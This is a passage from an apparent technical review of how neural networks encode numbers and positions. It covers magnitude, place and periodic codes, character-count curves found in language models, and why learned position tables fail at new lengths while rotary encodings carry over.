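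The other codes don't allow this shortcut. With learned embeddings, the current length is also represented by an untrained vector once it passes 20. With sinusoids, finding the difference requires multiplying inputs, which a single layer of weights can't do. Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick did not train a version without the current length, so it is an inference that the networks used the remaining length. *Unsupervised Sentence Compression using Denoising Auto-Encoders* (2018) describes an earlier system that was given the difference directly, as a single number that counts down to 0 at the desired length and then turns negative.

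In an experiment from *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (Trask, Hill and colleagues, 2018), an agent with an LSTM memory moved around a small grid and had to reach a red square at exactly time $T$. It received $T$ as a raw scalar at the start, together with images of the grid, but had no clock. Training used times from 5 to 12. When $T$ was greater than 12, the agent still arrived at time 12. This task differs from text generation in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

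A countdown can also fail if its code is poor. In *Progress Ratio Embeddings*, Botcazou, Amghar and colleagues (2025) trained a summarizer of about 400 million parameters with a separate position vector for each number of remaining tokens. On news articles, it missed the target length by an average of 1.6 tokens, compared with 19.2 without length control. Length control was much worse for targets above 350 tokens, where the countdown starts at values unfamiliar to the model before reaching familiar ones.

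Their alternative was to encode the fraction of the text already written, $r = t/L$, which lies between 0 and 1 for every target. This reduced the average miss to 0.5 tokens and carried over to unseen lengths. The code for $r$ is still made of sines and cosines, but the quantity it encodes no longer leaves its trained range. The drawback is that resolution falls as the target gets longer. One token changes $r$ by 0.02 when the target is 50 tokens and by 0.0025 when it is 400.

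### Returning the number that came in

Trask and colleagues trained networks to return the number they received. Each network had a scalar input, three hidden layers of eight units, and a scalar output. For each of many activation functions, the researchers trained 100 networks on numbers from −5 to 5, then tested them from −20 to 20. Every nonlinear activation function led to large errors outside the trained range, even though the input was a perfect magnitude code.

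A wider test, on whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000, shows how they failed. A network that always output 0 would have an average error of 500.

| Activation function in the hidden layers | Average error |
|---|---|
| Tanh | 493.7 |
| Sigmoid | 493.2 |
| ELU | 142.8 |
| ReLU | 83.6 |
| PReLU | 14.7 |
| None | below 0.0001 |

With tanh, each of the eight units in the last hidden layer stays between −1 and 1, so the output can't exceed the sum of the weights' absolute values plus the bias. Training only required outputs up to 5. A network would have an average error of 493.7 if its output levelled off at 6 or 7 in each direction. The number enters as a magnitude, but the first hidden layer turns it into a code that saturates.

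ReLU networks instead continue in straight lines, as the theorem of Xu and colleagues implies, but the slope can be wrong. An average error of 83.6 corresponds to a slope about 17 percent off, although a few very bad networks among the 100 could also produce that average. Training does little to correct such a slope near the edge of the data. If a network's slope is 17 percent too low after its last bend, at 4, its error is 0.17 at 5, 2.7 at 20 and 169 at 1,000.

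This task is in one respect harder than ending a sentence, because these networks had to produce an output larger than any in training, while the text generators only had to choose a familiar action at the right time.

### Units that restrict the slope

Trask and colleagues responded by changing the layer that processes the number. Their neural accumulator (NAC) is a linear layer without a bias or an activation function, whose weights come from two sets of trainable numbers:

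$$W = \tanh(\hat W)\odot\sigma(\hat M).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which lies between 0 and 1. The formula keeps every weight between −1 and 1 and biases it towards −1, 0 or 1. The layer therefore tends to add inputs, subtract them or leave them out without rescaling them, so it learns a slope of exactly 1 more easily than a slope of 0.83.

The neural arithmetic logic unit (NALU) adds a second path that works on logarithms, where multiplication becomes addition:

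$$y = g\odot Wx + (1-g)\odot \exp\!\big(W\log(|x|+\epsilon)\big).$$

A learned gate $g$ between 0 and 1 chooses between the paths, and the small constant $\epsilon$ avoids the logarithm of zero.

In one test, the networks had to add up two fixed parts of a list of 100 numbers and then combine the two sums, $a$ and $b$. Errors were scored on a scale where 0 is perfect and 100 is the error of an untrained network. Outside the trained range, the main baseline scored 42.6 on $a+b$, while both new units, the NAC and the NALU, scored 0. On $a\times b$, the NALU scored 0 and the NAC scored 33.3.

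The baseline for addition was weak because it used ReLU6, a version of ReLU that stops rising at 6. According to the paper's appendix, ordinary ReLU networks and a plain linear layer also scored 0 on $a+b$ outside the trained range, so addition didn't require the new units. The difference was clearer on subtraction, where ReLU scored 14.5 and the NAC scored 0.

The units helped recurrent networks. After training to count each digit in series of 10 images of handwritten digits, an LSTM was off by 198.5 on average after 1,000 images, compared with 3.3 for the NAC. But when the networks had to divide one running total by another, both units failed on longer sequences, with errors about ten or more times those of an untrained network. In the grid task, an agent with a NAC arrived on time for values of $T$ up to 19 but never arrived for values beyond 20.

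### One number vector in a language model

Golkar and colleagues' xVal changes both the input and the output of a language model. At the input, it multiplies one trained vector by the number's value. Ordinary language models output numbers by choosing among tokens, but xVal has a separate output that gives a single continuous value and is trained to reduce the squared error. Because their comparison changes both the input and the output, the results can't be credited to the input code alone.

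The clearest results come from gaps in the training data. In the simulated planetary systems used for training, the innermost planet's orbit had a size of either 1 or more than 1.16. On sizes in between, xVal's mean squared error was 0.00016, while four ways of writing numbers as text tokens gave errors from 0.004 to 0.012. Except for the one that wrote numbers digit by digit, the text codes never predicted a value the model hadn't seen for that quantity in training. On sizes that occurred in training, three of the four text codes had smaller errors than xVal.

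In another test, xVal, the continuous code, gave answers that were close but seldom exact. The model read a short list of entries with numbers between −3 and 3 and had to look one up. Training left out the numbers from 0.3 to 0.5. xVal's squared error was 0.003 on trained numbers and 0.0035 in this gap, while the error with one token for each number rose from 0.007 to 0.09. But the one-token code reproduced trained numbers correctly to three figures 99.9 percent of the time and numbers in the gap 34.5 percent of the time, compared with 6 and 1.5 percent for xVal.

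Golkar and colleagues call these tests out-of-distribution, but like their time-step test they measure only interpolation.

Davies, Aitsam and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Hamming Cliff*, offer a simple explanation for why a magnitude code fills such gaps. They trained networks with one output neuron to recognize chosen whole numbers, and changed only the binary pattern that stood for each number. The trained neuron also fired for other numbers whose patterns differed from a trained one in few enough places. These were the trained number's neighbours in a thermometer code, but they were scattered in ordinary binary, where adjacent numbers can differ in many digits. For example, 127 and 128 differ in all eight. In a one-hot code, any two numbers differ in exactly two places, so 20 is no closer to 21 than to 200. Davies and colleagues trained and tested within one fixed range.

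### When the target itself repeats

The ranking can reverse when the target repeats. In *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values*, Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues (2025) trained the same network, with five layers of 512 units, to output a wave given a position between 0 and 1. They trained it on positions below 0.7 and tested it on the rest. The network received the position as a raw scalar, as sines and cosines whose frequency doubled from each pair to the next, or as binary digits.

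The table gives the median error outside the trained range for a sine wave, with 16 binary digits or 16 sine-cosine pairs. A network that always predicted the average would have an error of 1.

| Cycles between 0 and 1 | Binary digits | Sines and cosines | Raw scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.996 |
| 22.63 | 0.018 | 0.972 | 0.994 |
| 17 | 0.293 | 0.353 | 0.990 |

With the raw scalar, the network's error was about 1 inside the trained range too. The network never learned the wave from this input, so the result is weak evidence of how the scalar extrapolates.

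The success at 24 cycles is explained by the second half of the range repeating the first half exactly. Moving the position by one half changes only the slowest sine-cosine pair or the first binary digit. A network that ignores that slowest feature will repeat its first-half answers in the second half, and they will be correct. At 22.63 cycles, repeating those answers would give an error of 1.66. The sinusoidal network did no better there than predicting the average, but the network with binary digits stayed accurate.

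Powell and colleagues don't know why. One difference is that each binary digit is always 0 or 1, and both values occur below 0.7, whereas the slowest sine-cosine pair enters a part of its cycle that training never reached. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of this difference. The first binary digit is 1 only from 0.5 upwards, so stopping training at 0.5 or earlier left that digit untrained, and in their experiments the predictions then failed at or before 0.5. Unused units in a thermometer code cause the same problem.

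The test is narrow. Each network learned one artificial, exactly repeating signal, and no prediction can go past 1, where the binary code ends. The ranking sometimes changed with other numbers of cycles, and the sinusoids did better than the digits just above 9, 15 and 17 cycles.

Several recent encodings for language models also build a number from parts that stay within a fixed set of values. Kreitner and colleagues' BitTokens method gives each number one token made of the bits of its sign, exponent and leading digits. Sadeghi, Momtazi and Safabakhsh (2026), in *Neural Isomorphic Fields*, use a separate slot for each decimal place and train small networks to add and multiply the resulting vectors. A version of their method trained on at most 25 digits was more than 99.7 percent accurate on numbers of up to 200 digits, provided that the parts of each number stayed within the trained lengths.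 Inside a language model, these operations raised accuracy on word problems with 14 to 20 digits from 12.0 to 39.7 percent.

### Continuous numbers in and out of a transformer

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, tested transformers that receive and return continuous values. Each prompt contained points from an unknown polynomial, and the model had to give the polynomial's value at a new point. In training, the inputs and the coefficients lay between −1 and 1. The researchers then widened the range of the coefficients but kept the inputs between −1 and 1.

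For straight lines, the mean squared error was 0.000009 in the trained range. It rose to 0.04 when the coefficients could be twice as large, 4.3 at five times and 27 at ten times. Always answering 0 would give an error of about 44 at ten times. Ordinary least squares finds the right line every time, because the points have no noise and determine the line.

Far outside the range, the transformer's predictions levelled off at a fixed upper and lower value. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) had reported such limits for linear functions and traced them to the smallest and largest values in training. Naim and colleagues prove that some limit must exist whenever the output layer reads a normalized vector. Layer norm with scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ keeps a vector of $d$ numbers within a size of

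$$\max_i|\gamma_i|\,\sqrt d + \lVert\beta\rVert,$$

and a continuous output layer can give only a bounded range of answers on such vectors. Normalization inside the earlier layers has no such effect by itself, because the residual stream can carry a large value past it.

Naim and colleagues trained a new model without the final normalization, which removed the ceiling on its output. The model did very well in the trained range, but its error still grew sharply as the coefficients increased. They found a second cause in attention, which concentrated on a few of the points in the prompt when accurate prediction required all of them. Other number encodings changed the size of the errors but did not prevent the collapse. Dividing each prompt's values by their own scale and multiplying the prediction by that scale afterwards did not prevent it either.

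## How do language models track character counts, and why not on one magnitude direction?

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose a code and gave it to the network. A language model has to develop its own codes. The best-studied one is the character count that Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps in text with a fixed line width. This count lies on a curve and behaves much like a place code. Gurnee and colleagues, who first published these findings in October 2025, also gave reasons why a single magnitude direction would work badly.

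### What the model has to work out

Emails, source code and court rulings often keep every line within a fixed width. To predict the next token in such a text, a model has to work out whether the next word fits on the current line. Tokens aren't labeled with their length, so the model must count the characters since the last line break, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

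In the study's main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42. The word "tin" with its space needs 4 more characters and would fit, but "aluminum" needs 9 and would not. The model should therefore predict a newline when the next word is "aluminum", and it does with probability 0.79.

The researchers removed the newlines from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150, in steps of 5. At every width they checked, the model placed newlines correctly with high probability by the third line.

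### Ten features along one curve

Gurnee and colleagues first broke the activations down with a dictionary, a separately trained model that represents each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a set of ten million. Ten of these features track the character count. Each responds over a limited range, for example from 35 to 55 or from 45 to 65, and two are active for most counts. The ranges widen as the count rises, as they do for the number detectors in Dehaene's model. Dictionaries of other sizes produced features with very similar tuning curves, so the pattern doesn't depend on one dictionary.

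The researchers then averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150 and looked for the directions in which these averages vary most. Six directions captured 95 percent of the variance. The averages trace a helix-like curve in the first three directions and a more complicated twist in the other three. Rebuilding the averages from the ten features alone gives almost the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature, so the features and the curve describe the same code.

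In the place codes described earlier, distant values have almost nothing in common. Here the similarity between two counts falls as they move apart, becomes negative, and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing and trace it to a shortage of dimensions. If 150 vectors each resemble only their neighbours, they need many dimensions. For counts arranged in a circle of $N$ steps, the best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the largest waves that make up the bump:

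$$\text{similarity}(m,n) \approx \sum_{k} a_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(m-n)}{N}\right).$$

A bump made of a few waves has ripples on both sides. Each wave corresponds to one sine-cosine pair, so a place code compressed into a few dimensions is close to a periodic code. The match is only approximate in Claude, where waves explain up to 10 percent less of the variance than the same number of best-fitting directions. One reason is that the bumps widen, which pure waves can't reproduce.

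The model also uses this curve. Removing the curve's subspace from an early layer greatly increased the prediction error where the next token was a newline and had little effect elsewhere. In the "aluminum" example, the researchers swapped averages, as mentioned earlier, at the last two tokens in three early layers. Changing only the six main dimensions was enough to control whether the model broke the line.

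### Why a linear probe fits a curved code

A linear probe can reach the R-squared of 0.985 reported earlier as long as the curve rises fairly steadily along one direction. A helix does this along its axis, whatever happens in the other dimensions. Even a curve that goes around a flat circle exactly once over the range would give a linear probe an R-squared of $6/\pi^2$, or about 0.61.

The explained variance is also high despite errors large enough to matter for this task. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the unexplained 1.5 percent of the variance would correspond to a typical error of about 5 characters, which is small compared with 150 but longer than many words. A second set of probes, which classified the count as one of the 150 possible values, also had a typical error of 5.

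A better linear fit does not guarantee better line breaking. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the measurements in several open-weight models. In the Pythia family, the 160-million-parameter model had a slightly better linear probe than the 410-million-parameter model, with an R-squared of 0.744 against 0.724. Yet it predicted only 36 percent of newlines correctly, compared with 64 percent for the larger model.

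### Comparing the count with the line width

The model stores the width of each earlier line on another curve of counts, at the newline token that ends the line. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare this width with the current count. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and an equal width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine of about 0.25. A boundary head's query and key matrices raise the cosine to almost 1 and shift the alignment so that each count best matches a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the newline when the current line is nearly full.

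This works like the rotation of a sine-cosine pair described earlier. If the query matrix turns the code for count $i$ forward by $\epsilon$ steps, the dot product with the code for width $k$ is largest at $i = k-\epsilon$, so the same matrix works for every width. With $\epsilon = 5$, the head responds most strongly at 45 characters on a 50-character line and at 95 on a 100-character line.

One head gives only a coarse estimate of the characters left on the line. For example, the first boundary head's output is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Other heads use different offsets, and the heads' outputs add up to a curve in two dimensions that separates all the values. The model then represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word on nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. When tested on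 individual tokens, a boundary fitted to averages ranked a place that needed a newline above one that didn't 91 percent of the time.

### The case against one direction

The first reason for a curve is that attention compares values using dot products. If the character count $i$ and the line width $k$ each lay on one direction, their dot product would be proportional to $i \times k$, which keeps rising with the count instead of peaking when the line is full. The product would be 2,250 for a count of 45 on a 50-character line and 2,300 for a count of 23 on a 100-character line. An attention head that responded near the end of the first line would therefore also respond less than a quarter of the way through the second.

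This argument applies to attention scores and not to every kind of comparison. When both numbers are available at the same token, a linear layer can subtract one from the other, as the text generators with scalar inputs probably did. Attention could also find the match without rotation, because

$$-\tfrac12(i-k)^2 = ik-\tfrac12 i^2-\tfrac12 k^2$$

is the dot product of $(i,\,-\tfrac12 i^2,\,1)$ and $(k,\,1,\,-\tfrac12 k^2)$. But these vectors also trace curves, and their size grows with the square of the count, to more than 11,000 at a count of 150.

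Another reason is resolution, because neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to stand out from noise. On a straight line from zero, this makes the vector for 150 about 150 times as long as the vector for 1, whereas a curve can separate the counts without such growth. Inside a sphere of radius 1, 150 evenly spaced points are 0.013 apart on a straight line and 0.042 apart around a circle. If the code combines three circles with periods of 150, 75 and 50 and the same total size, the distance is 0.090, almost seven times that on the line. However, the circles also make the counts 1 and 150 neighbours. A helix avoids this because its height changes with the count.

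Normalization makes a straight line an even worse way to represent counts. Once all vectors have the same length, only their angles can encode the count, and a straight line spans at most 180 degrees, however long it is. Large counts therefore crowd together, as in the earlier normalization example.

These reasons explain a code that the researchers had already found, and they did not train a model with a straight code for comparison. The number of characters left, which they studied only below 40, gives the reasons some support because it needs less resolution than the full count and its curve fits mostly in two dimensions instead of six.

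Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) partially tested this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They trained a small add-on to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that pushed the count in an early layer towards a chosen shape. The training never used the model's predictions. Without the add-on, the model missed the correct place for a line break by 13.5 characters on average. This error fell to 7.3 characters with a helix as the target, 8.4 with evenly spaced points on a line, and 7.9 when one direction was trained to give the count itself.

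The helix did best, but by less than one might expect from the argument. The straight targets constrained only one direction and left the rest of the curve in place, and later layers had already learned to use that curve. So the test doesn't show how a model would do if it had used a straight code from the start.

### How far the counter can reach

Attention heads in the first two layers compute the character count. Gurnee and colleagues explain the principle with a simplified head that starts with all its attention on the last newline. Each later token receives a fixed share $\alpha$ of the attention, which leaves $1-\alpha j$ on the newline after $j$ tokens. The newline adds nothing to the output, and each token adds a vector in one fixed direction, with length proportional to the token's number of characters. The output is therefore $\alpha$ times the character count, which is a magnitude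 code.

This code works only up to $1/\alpha$ tokens. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the attention weight on the newline reaches zero after 20 tokens, or about 90 characters at 4.5 characters per token. After 30 tokens the weight would have to be −0.5, which the softmax can't produce.

The softmax formula also shows what the head needs in order to count evenly up to that point. If the newline has score $s$ and every other token has score 0, each token gets the weight

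$$\frac{1}{e^{s}+j}.$$

To keep this equal to $\alpha$, the newline's score must fall as the line grows, until $e^s$ reaches zero at $j = 1/\alpha$. If the score stays fixed, each token adds less to the output than the one before. With $e^s = 20$ and tokens of 4.5 characters, the output is 1.5 after 10 tokens, 2.25 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.4 after 60. It approaches but never exceeds 4.5, the average token length, which doesn't depend on the length of the line.

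The real heads work over shorter ranges. One first-layer head attends to the newline for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over the preceding four to eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, its output is weighted toward counts from 5 to 20. After that, its output settles near 40 and shifts up or down with the length of the recent tokens. Other heads cover different ranges. Each head's output lies almost along a straight ray, and the outputs add up to the curve. The five main first-layer heads explain 93 percent of the variance in the count, and 11 heads from the first two layers explain 97 percent.

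Because these heads use the newline as their starting point, the count can fail at familiar lengths too. The string "@@" marks positions in files that list changes to code. When the researchers inserted it into the "aluminum" example without changing the line length, some heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break.

The mechanism suggests that the counters should fail first on very long lines. Past the range of the longest-reaching head, every head gives its default output and the count stops growing. A line of 150 characters has about 33 tokens, and a line of 300 about 67. The features may last somewhat longer because the widest bumps lie at the top of the range, but they should eventually fade or stay fixed.

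The rotation in the boundary heads would still work if the curves for count and width kept turning at the same rate. But if both curves stop turning, the two codes will match too soon. On a 250-character line, a count of 160 might look the same as a width of 250, and the model would break the line far too early. The last comparison should cause less trouble because it uses only the characters left and the length of a word, which both stay in a familiar range.

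Gurnee and colleagues did not test any of this, because their lines stopped at 150 characters. The trained range may well be wider than that, since Claude 3.5 Haiku's training text probably included much longer lines, although text regularly wrapped at such widths is presumably rare.

### The same curve in open models

T-Tech wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and found similar curves in models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. In all of these models, three directions accounted for at least 93.9 percent of the variance of the averages. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, features with hill-shaped tuning curves covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 149. The count was clearest somewhat later than in Claude, usually between the third and the sixth layer.

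How well a model predicted line breaks depended on more than its size. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 20 percent of newlines correctly, compared with 64 percent for a smaller Pythia model and up to 78 percent for models in the Gemma-2 family. T-Tech suspects differences in the training text explain the gap.

The averages turn around a centre in the two main directions as the character count rises. T-Tech fitted a constant rate of turning and calculated how many characters a full turn would take.

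| Model | Fitted period | Period implied by the average turn per character |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 154.7 | 186 |
| Qwen3-8B | 154.2 | 189 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 155.1 | 205 |
| GPT-2 | 177.1 | 198 |

The first three fitted periods are very close to the line width of 150. The models may have adapted a periodic code to the width of the text, but the fitting method alone could produce a similar number. For example, it gives a period of about 170 for a simple arch with coordinates $\cos(\pi n/150)$ and $\cos(2\pi n/150)$, which never completes a turn between 0 and 150. The last column, calculated from T-Tech's figures for the average turn, also shows that the rate isn't constant, since a steady rotation would give the same number in both columns. Wrapping the text at 100 characters would show whether the period follows the width, but T-Tech used only 150.

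The boundary heads have counterparts in another model. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writing sentences with a given number of words. Three heads in one layer read the target length, and each responds most at a different distance from the end. With random strings of 5 to 49 characters, the codes for current position and target length again lay on matching curves, with ringing.

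The model can also infer the target from examples. After two strings of equal length, it predicts that a third will end at about the same point. When the researchers replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with those from shorter strings, the model predicted a shorter third string. Dunefsky and colleagues found that sentences almost always had the right length when the target was below 11 words. Errors grew slowly with longer targets, to a median of just under 4 words at a target of 24. Sentences of these lengths are common in ordinary text, so the errors are probably not failures of extrapolation.

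### Lines of up to 300 characters

Todd and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on line widths up to 300 characters and found that its errors grew with the width. They also fitted a helix with a period of 155 characters to the activations. The helix explained 69 percent of the variance between 20 and 150 characters but 18 percent between 20 and 300, because the real curve does not make a second turn in these dimensions. The count in this model is therefore not a code that repeats every 155 characters.

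The three main directions must still carry useful information past a width of 150 characters, even though the helix no longer describes it. Removing them raised the average error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at a width of 150, and the damage was greater on wider lines.

Much of the error also comes from something other than counting. When the context held only one to three earlier lines, the model missed by 32.9 characters on average, compared with 13.5 overall. It may not yet have inferred the line width. The largest errors were line breaks 40 to more than 100 characters too early, which is what stalled counters would produce. But the scoring could record only early errors, because the test text always broke before the line was full.

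Ordinary fine-tuning on lines of 20 to 150 characters reduced the average error over the whole test to 4.6 characters, with the largest gains on wide lines with few earlier examples. The model became much better on lines longer than 150 characters, perhaps because it learned to infer the width from fewer lines. But it did not continue the helix, whose fit between 20 and 300 barely changed, from 18 to 19 percent. Copying only the fine-tuned model's helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only slightly, from 13.5 to 12.9.

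In a second task in the same study, Todd and colleagues tested a code that completed its cycle in training. The model answered questions such as which month comes four months after June. With months numbered from 1, they trained an add-on on questions where the starting month plus the months added totalled at most 24, and tested it on totals up to 96. The targets were circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, and the trained offsets, which went up to 23, covered each circle at least once. On totals from 49 to 96, accuracy rose from 27 to 68 percent, compared with 59 percent for the best ordinary fine-tuning. However, the model had already seen numbers up to 95 many times, so the add-on improved an existing code rather than creating one for new values.

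The same doubt applies to the line-breaking results. None of these studies trained a model from scratch on text with a known maximum width and then tested longer lines. The results show that performance declines gradually in a model with a curved code, but not where that model's trained range ends.

### Brackets, indentation and tables

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, asked whether similar curves appear for other ordered quantities. In two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B, they counted the directions needed to capture 90 percent of the variance between the averages for each value.

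| Quantity | Values tested | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0 to 10 | 1 |
| Table column | 0 to 8 | 1 |
| Indentation level | 0 to 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Table row | 0 to 14 | 1 to 4 |
| Power of ten of a number | 0 to 8 | 4 to 5 |

One direction is enough for bracket depth, but in the smaller Gemma model that direction mostly separates depth 0 from all other depths, so it is not clear evidence of a magnitude code. The averages for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction. The probe was almost perfectly accurate in training but only 53 to 57 percent accurate on new tokens. The power of ten was not clearly ordered along the main directions, although a linear probe could partly recover it.

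Bassi and Tomar suggest that simple codes arise when the token reveals the value, while quantities that depend on other tokens need more dimensions. Bracket depth fits this explanation badly, since it depends on every bracket opened or closed earlier. For indentation, some heads in Qwen3-4B strongly changed the distances between values while keeping their order, much as the boundary heads do in Claude. The Gemma models showed far less of this.

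Replacing a token's components along the three main directions with those from a token of a different value sharply reduced the probes' accuracy. For indentation in the smaller Gemma model, accuracy fell from 93 to 43 percent, while replacing components along three random directions made almost no difference. This shows which directions the probes rely on, but the researchers did not test whether the replacement changed the models' predictions.

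Some of these codes may need few dimensions partly because their range is short. A model that has to separate only nine table columns doesn't need much resolution. Gurnee and colleagues found that for larger tables in Claude 3.5 Haiku, both row and column numbers lay on curves with ringing, as the character count does.

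## Why do learned position tables fail at new lengths while relative schemes carry over?

A language model has to learn its own code for the number of characters on a line, but its designers choose how it receives the position of each token. Researchers can therefore train the same attention head with different position encodings and test which ones still work on longer inputs. Learned position tables usually fail as soon as an input goes past the positions seen in training. Relative schemes, which depend only on the distance between two tokens, often still work on inputs much longer than those in training.

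### Four position encodings

Token positions start at 0. Let $x_n$ be the vector of the current token, at position $n$, and $x_t$ the vector of an earlier token, at position $t$. The distance between them is $\delta = n-t$. Each encoding changes the attention score between the two tokens.

A learned position table adds a trained vector $p_t$ to the token at position $t$. If the matrix $W$ combines the head's query and key weights, the score is

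$$(x_n+p_n)^\top W\,(x_t+p_t).$$

A learned position table amounts to a one-hot code, the most extreme kind of place code. Neighbouring rows share no parameters, so training has to set each one separately.

ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which Press and colleagues introduced, leaves the token vectors alone and subtracts a penalty that grows with distance:

$$x_n^\top W x_t - m\,\delta.$$

Each head has a fixed slope $m$. This is a magnitude code for distance.

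The T5 bias takes its name from a Google language model. It sorts distances into ranges, called buckets, and adds one trained number per bucket:

$$x_n^\top W x_t + b_{\mathrm{bucket}(\delta)}.$$

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) uses a place code for distance, with 32 buckets and a maximum distance of 128. All distances beyond the maximum share the last bucket. In the usual version for left-to-right models, distances 0 to 15 each have their own bucket, and longer distances are grouped into the other 16.

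Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates pairs of entries in the query and key vectors by angles proportional to position:

$$(R_n W_Q x_n)^\top (R_t W_K x_t).$$

Here $R_t$ rotates pair $i$ by the angle $t\theta_i$, usually with $\theta_i = 10{,}000^{-2(i-1)/D}$ for a head of width $D$. This encodes position periodically, but the attention score depends only on the distance between positions, as a later derivation shows.

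| Encoding | Closest code | What is new in a longer input |
|---|---|---|
| Learned table | place code for position | rows that training never used |
| ALiBi | magnitude code for distance | larger penalties on the same line |
| T5 bias | place code for distance | distances in the last buckets |
| RoPE | periodic code | some pairs reach new angles |

### Copying the token K places back

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, designed a task that depends only on position. Each sequence contains random tokens from a vocabulary of 20, and the model must output the token $K$ places before the last one. The model is a single attention head of width 64 with a linear output layer. They trained it on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens and tested it on sequences of up to 48. Random guessing would be right 5 percent of the time.

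With $K=1$, the RoPE head and the learned-table head were both 100 percent accurate at length 12. At length 48, the RoPE head was still 83 percent accurate with $K=1$ and 100 percent accurate with $K=2$. The learned-table head was about 7 percent accurate at the new lengths, which is close to guessing.

### The new rows receive no gradient

Training sequences have at most 16 tokens, so they use only rows 0 to 15 of the table. Later rows never enter the computation, and changing them would not change the loss $\mathcal L$:

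$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial p_j} = 0 \quad\text{for } j \ge 16.$$

Only weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step, can change these rows. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$, the gradient-descent update is $p_j \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,p_j$. A row therefore keeps its random starting value or shrinks towards zero, and either way it contains nothing about the task. A place-code unit for 30 stays untrained for the same reason when training stops at 20.

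Measurements with $K=2$ agree with the proof. Without weight decay, the unused rows had an average norm of 8.08, close to the trained rows' 8.18. With a decay of 0.0001, the unused rows shrank to 0.20 and the trained rows to 3.83. Accuracy on new lengths was 8 percent without decay and 10 percent with it. So the table fails because the unused rows are untrained, regardless of how large they are.

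At length 48 with $K=2$, the head has to match row 47 with row 45, and it has never used either. If weight decay has shrunk $p_{47}$ to almost nothing, the only learned positional term left in the score is $x_n^\top W p_t$, which depends on the earlier token's position $t$ but not on $n$. The head therefore favors the same trained positions however long the sequence is. Singh and colleagues call this position pinning. With the strongest decay, the favored position averaged 12.7, close to the target's position of 13 in the longest training sequences. Without decay, it averaged 7.3 and varied more between runs.

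Reusing the trained rows doesn't help. Clamping gives every later position the last trained row. At length 48, this means 33 tokens share that row, so the head can't pick out the one two places back. Interpolation stretches the 16 trained rows over all 48 positions. Each row then covers about three tokens, so a head trained to attend two rows back attends about six tokens back. Singh and colleagues tried both repairs, and also rescaled the position indices, but accuracy stayed at 5 to 6 percent each time. Drawing random position indices during training does work, because it trains the later rows.

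The researchers also trained larger transformers, with two layers and four heads, to copy a whole sequence shifted by three places, again on lengths up to 16. With a learned table, accuracy was 66 percent at length 24, 51 percent at 32 and 37 percent at 48. These figures are close to the share of trained positions in each sequence (67, 50 and 33 percent), because the model was right on those positions and close to guessing on the rest. With RoPE, accuracy was still 100 percent at length 48.

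### Rotary scores depend only on distance

Rotary scores use the property of sine-cosine pairs derived earlier, that comparing two positions leaves only their difference. Here it takes the form $R_n^\top R_t = R_{t-n}$, and the score becomes

$$(R_nW_Qx_n)^\top(R_tW_Kx_t) = x_n^\top W_Q^\top R_{t-n} W_K x_t.$$

For a given pair of tokens, only their distance matters. This property, called distance equivariance, holds for any weights, so it needs no training. A preference for the token two places back therefore carries over from length 16 to length 48. In every run and at every length that Singh and colleagues tested, attention was highest exactly $K$ places back.

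The proof doesn't fully explain this success, because a sequence of 48 tokens also contains distances from 16 to 47, which are new. Equivariance alone doesn't prevent a token at one of these distances from scoring higher than the target. Some rotary pairs also reach angles at these distances that they didn't reach in training. In a head of width 64, the 32 pairs have periods of about 6.3, 8.4, 11.2, 14.9 and 19.9 tokens, and so on up to about 47,000. Only the first four complete a turn within the trained distances.

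The missing part is how the pairs line up. Averaged over random tokens, the score of the trained head is approximately

$$\phi(\delta) = \rho^2\sum_i w_i\cos\big((\delta-K)\,\theta_i\big), \qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

where $\rho^2$ sets the overall size. At distance $K$ every cosine equals 1. At any other distance at least one is smaller, unless all the active pairs have made a whole number of turns. No new distance can overtake the target on average, although training never tested those distances. With equal weights on all pairs, the sum at four or more tokens from the target never exceeds 75 percent of its peak.

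This formula requires the query and key vectors to share a common component, which Singh and colleagues call a carrier, with the query's copy rotated by $K$ steps. With $K=2$, they found that the carrier accounted for 82 percent of the keys' squared length and 86 percent of the queries', compared with 1.6 percent for vectors with no shared direction. They don't prove that training must lead to this arrangement. When $K=1$, the average score instead peaks at the current token itself, and the head has to suppress that token in another way.

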